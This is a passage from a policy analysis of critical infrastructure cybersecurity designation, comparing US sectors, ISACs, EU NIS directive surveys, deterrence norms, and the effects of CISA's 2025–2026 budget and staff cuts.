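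Transport was improving from a low base. TSA had long neglected pipelines, but Brooks and colleagues found that after the Colonial Pipeline attack it had more money and was taking security more seriously. Water was among the weakest sectors. EPA had a handful of people working on cybersecurity for nearly 70,000 drinking water and wastewater systems, and Congress refused its request for a $25 million grant programme in 2023.

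Electricity, pipelines and water have all been designated critical infrastructure for more than twenty years. Differences in their security follow the size and wealth of the companies and the strength of the law. Electricity companies must meet compulsory standards, pipelines have had binding orders since 2021, and most waterworks have few duties. EPA was the only lead agency tracking its own effectiveness, yet its sector, water, was among the weakest. That is a problem for anyone who trusts self-assessment, though EPA may have been honestly measuring something it lacked the means to improve.

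Rules and voluntary cooperation can also support each other, since companies that must meet a standard have a reason to discuss how to meet it. According to the Congressional Research Service, oil and gas groups have been most active in partnerships where regulation is heavy, as in offshore drilling, and there is little sign of comparable work onshore, where regulation is lighter.

Colonial Pipeline had been on the critical infrastructure list since the 1990s, with TSA and the Department of Transportation as its lead agencies. When it was attacked, it told the FBI, which took several hours to tell CISA, and neither Colonial nor the FBI immediately informed the two lead agencies. CISA's acting director testified that he did not believe Colonial would have called his agency at all. The White House had the Energy Department, which was not a lead agency for pipelines, coordinate the response,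 and most accounts praise its work.

Officials appear to have confused activity with safety in some sector plans. The chemical sector's 2015 plan measured progress partly by counting the tours offered and attended and the training products developed. Brooks and colleagues found that several other plans had no measures of progress, and that no agency had updated its plan since 2015, although official policy called for a new one every four years.

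The chemical industry may yet provide better evidence. Until July 2023, a federal programme required high-risk chemical plants to take security measures against terrorists, and CISA inspected the plants. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but the bill stalled in the Senate and the requirement lapsed. The sector remained designated as critical infrastructure and CISA kept offering voluntary help, so comparing the same plants before and after the lapse would show what the requirement had added. This would require access to the plants, which officials can now inspect only by invitation.

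### Two ISACs

The food and space industries offer a similar rough comparison. Food companies let their ISAC close in 2008 even though their industry was designated critical infrastructure, while space companies have run one since 2019 without designation. Designation was therefore neither enough to sustain an ISAC nor necessary to start one.

The food and space cases can't prove more than that, and they come from different decades. Food companies had little to warn each other about in 2008, when ransomware gangs barely existed. They relaunched their information-sharing group in 2023, two years after a ransomware attack closed meat plants belonging to JBS, one of the world's largest meat producers. Space companies were already worried about foreign governments in 2019, and many sold to the armed forces. Both histories fit May and Koski's finding that companies organise when they each face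 a specific threat.

The space case also shows why a simple comparison would overstate the benefits of designation. Industries that have already organised themselves are more likely to ask to be designated, and some founders of the space ISAC also campaigned for a space sector. If officials had agreed in 2021, a later study might have credited designation with an ISAC that already existed.

The National Council of ISACs had 24 members in July 2025, more than the number of critical infrastructure sectors. Money seems to affect membership more than designation does. The elections ISAC, for instance, had members in fewer states after it began charging for membership. Industries made up of small public bodies need outside funding for an ISAC, which richer industries can pay for themselves.

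### The European surveys

Europe has better data because the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, regularly surveys what organisations covered by the NIS directives spend on security. For its 2024 report, ENISA surveyed 1,350 organisations in all 27 member states. Some were in sectors that the 2016 directive had covered for years, and others were in sectors that NIS2 was about to cover for the first time, so the survey comes close to comparing designated organisations with undesignated ones.

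Organisations in the older sectors did better on several measures of how they governed and managed cyber risk, and took part in more exercises and other preparation. ENISA attributed this to the first directive. The newer sectors spent about as much on security, so bigger budgets apparently don't explain the difference. The directive may have led the older sectors to use the money better. It is equally plausible that legislators chose banks, power companies and airlines in 2016 because those industries were already more advanced. ENISA had no survey from before 2016 with which to test either explanation.

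Spending is also an uncertain guide to results. An earlier ENISA report, from 2020, found that EU organisations spent on average 41 per cent less on information security than American ones, although many of the EU organisations had legal duties. Salaries, lawsuits and company sizes differ so much between the EU and the United States that the gap is weak evidence about either system.

The next edition, published in December 2025, had about 1,080 respondents. About 70 per cent named compliance with regulation as a main reason for their security spending, and about four in ten said it had improved their risk management. This is good evidence that binding rules get managers' attention, but weaker evidence that they improve safety, because the respondents had chosen and run the measures they were judging. The survey also could not show much about NIS2 itself, since many national laws were new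 or not yet in place.

ENISA has also ranked sectors by how mature their security is compared with how much depends on them. In its March 2025 report, electricity, telecoms and banking came out ahead, which the agency attributed partly to years of regulation and investment. It placed six others in a "risk zone", where security lagged furthest behind importance: space, public administration, managed IT services, shipping, health care and gas. The 2016 directive had not covered the first three, which supports the case for regulation. But it had covered health care, shipping and gas from the start. Hospitals in particular have old equipment and little spare money, and the directive gave them new duties without funding.

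### Deterring foreign governments

When Johnson designated election systems in 2017, he hoped this would also warn other countries to leave them alone. A United Nations norm supports the idea. In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". Each country decides for itself what is critical, so publishing a list makes clear what the norm covers.

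The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and over NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and disrupted hospitals, ports and factories in many countries. The EU, Britain and the United States say Russia disabled a satellite internet network about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. UN members, including Russia, have reaffirmed the report's norm against damaging critical infrastructure several times since 2015, including between these attacks.

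The norm is weak partly because it is voluntary and forbids only activity that breaks a state's obligations under international law and intentionally does damage. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign to prepare for sabotage, has hidden inside American networks without shutting them down. China denies involvement, but it could also argue that the campaign has not yet damaged anything. The norm would apply only once the hackers used their access, when it would be too late to deter them.

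In June 2021, Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of the 16 sectors, which he said should be off limits to cyberattacks. Three months later BlackMatter, a ransomware gang that researchers linked to Russia, attacked NEW Cooperative, a grain business in Iowa. The gang had promised on its website not to attack critical infrastructure. The cooperative's negotiator pointed out that food was on the American list, and BlackMatter replied that the company did not qualify. The gang evidently saw some value in appearing to spare critical targets, but it used its own list of what counted as critical.

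FBI figures don't suggest that criminals took much notice afterwards either. Organisations in the 16 sectors made 36 per cent of the ransomware complaints the bureau received in 2022 (870 of 2,385) and 42 per cent in 2023. More victims may have come forward, but if the list had deterred criminals, or persuaded governments to restrain them, the share should have fallen.

Supporters can reply that nobody can count the attacks that designation deterred. No foreign government has used a cyberattack to black out an American city, and some restraint must lie behind that, but fear of American military power is a more likely cause than designation. Iranian hackers targeted election systems in 2020, after those systems had been designated, and probably did so again in Arizona in 2025. The list also makes a poor warning because it covers hotels and shopping centres as well as dams and reactors. No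 foreign government would believe that the United States would treat an attack on a hotel booking system as it would an attack on a dam. A shorter list might be more believable, but publishing one would tell an enemy which targets mattered most.

### CISA after the cuts

The help that comes with designation depends on the people who provide it. CISA had 3,294 positions in 2025, and Trump asked Congress to reduce them to 2,324 for the 2026 fiscal year. He also proposed to cut the agency's budget from $2.87 billion to $2.38 billion. The Congressional Research Service gives the proposed changes to the agency's main operating programmes, in millions of dollars:

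| Programme | 2025 | Request for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,182 | 966 |
| Infrastructure security | 159 | 303, of which 238 came from an office due to close |
| Regional offices, intelligence and operations | 228 | 182 |
| Analysis of risks across sectors | 134 | 36 |
| Work with sectors and their councils | 100 | 38 |

The request would have cut the cybersecurity programme, which also defends federal agencies' own networks, by less than a fifth. Risk analysis and work with the councils, the two programmes closest to the sector system, would have lost about 73 and 62 per cent of their funding. The White House therefore proposed to keep all 16 sectors but remove most of the money for dealing with them.

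Congress limited the cut to around $300 million, according to McKay, but about a third of CISA's staff left through layoffs, resignations and retirements. Trump has asked for roughly $2.49 billion for fiscal 2027, $386 million less than CISA had in 2025. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told McKay that the proposal put most or all of CISA's remaining field operations for infrastructure operators at risk.

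CISA is hiring again. MeriTalk reported in June 2026 that the agency expected to make about 180 tentative offers that month, towards a target of 329 hires. Meeting that target would replace about a third of the roughly 1,000 people who had left, and even the 600 hires Mullin promised would leave the agency several hundred short of its former size. In June, Mullin described it as "about half-staffed from what we need to be", according to Smalley. Jobs filled this winter could come under threat again in the 2027 budget, which gives people less reason to leave a private employer for them.

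CISA is also changing the kind of person it hires. In September Andersen said he wanted experts with broad knowledge of infrastructure whom he could move between problems from day to day (Geller 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). This is sensible for a small agency when most break-ins exploit the same ordinary weaknesses in every industry, but it is worse for operators with unusual equipment. A waterworks manager who wants to cut a controller off from the internet needs to know whether the pumps will still add the right amount of chlorine, and a generalist may not be able to say. EPA would have to supply that expertise, and it has only a handful of cybersecurity staff.

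This choice also weakens one argument for adding sectors. Advocates expect a new sector to bring officials who understand the industry, but the agency most likely to lead an AI or data centre sector has decided it can't afford many specialists.

At the end of August, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment that its regional staff carried out for infrastructure operators. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, attributed the decision to workload, while CISA said the services were redundant. Tatyana Bolton, who runs a coalition of industrial security companies, blamed "severe budget cuts". Healey (2026), in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*, argues that the government must replace the assessments with something better. DHS had a history of not recording whether companies acted on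 its assessments, so outsiders have little means of judging how much protection was lost.

Some assessments continue, and they show why averages would be useful. *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* (Bennet, 2026) describes a recent exercise in which CISA's own hackers tested two critical infrastructure organisations. One of the two failed to detect and contain the intrusion. Both had the same status and presumably the same access to federal advice, so defences can vary widely among designated organisations. A sample of two can't show how common such failures are.

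CISA has also had a small part in federal work on AI. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and by May 2026 it had not appointed another. It also did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos model in the first round, when other agencies did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An unnamed industry source told Axios that companies were less sure whom to share threat information with. Geller reported in November that CISA was not on the White House's AI task force, which suggests that its role was still small after the spring. A company that joins the list because of AI could learn about new AI threats before its main federal contact does.

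Congress may soon have more information about CISA and the lead agencies. In August, five House Democrats asked GAO to study CISA's staff cuts, saying that Congress knew too little about them, according to *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* (Geller, 2026). A Democratic bill introduced in September would order an assessment of CISA's workforce like those the armed forces carry out, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). CISA's October strategy includes a yearlong schedule for reviewing its own services and reporting progress, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). GAO must also report on the lead agencies every four years, and its next report is due in early 2027. These reviews will probably cover staff, services and plans. They will not show whether the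 help worked unless someone also records break-ins and recovery times.

### Lead agencies and European supervisors

Other American lead agencies were short of money before the cuts began. Officials for 13 of the 16 sectors told GAO in 2023 that they planned to ask for more resources, including some who already had dedicated staff or budgets. Some said that without dedicated funding the work was a "collateral duty" that staff fit around their main jobs. Officials for ten sectors were also waiting for new CISA guidance before carrying out some of the duties Congress gave them in 2021. CISA planned to publish ways of measuring the agencies' effectiveness in the same set of documents, and that work has been waiting for the White House to review NSM-22.

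In the European Union, national authorities have stronger powers but many more organisations to supervise. NIS2 requires each member state to give its authorities adequate resources but sets no minimum, and there appears to be no public count of supervisors across the EU. In Germany, for example, the new law raised the number of organisations under the Federal Office for Information Security from about 4,500 to about 29,500. The office has fewer than 2,000 staff, most of whom do work other than supervision, such as protecting government networks and testing products.

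The German government estimates that roughly 8,000 of the 29,500 companies are in the class that faces routine supervision. If, for illustration, the office had 100 inspectors and each completed ten full audits a year, it would take eight years to visit them all. The authorities can ask for documents or order companies to commission their own audits, which lets the same staff cover more companies, but staff still have to read the results. The Commission's proposal to move many mid-sized companies into the lighter class would reduce the time needed by excusing them from routine checks.

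Supervisors also have to recruit from the same small pool of security staff as the companies they inspect. In ENISA's 2024 survey, 89 per cent of organisations expected to need more security staff to comply with NIS2. Companies can usually pay more than governments, so the directive's duties make it harder for governments to hire the people who would enforce it.
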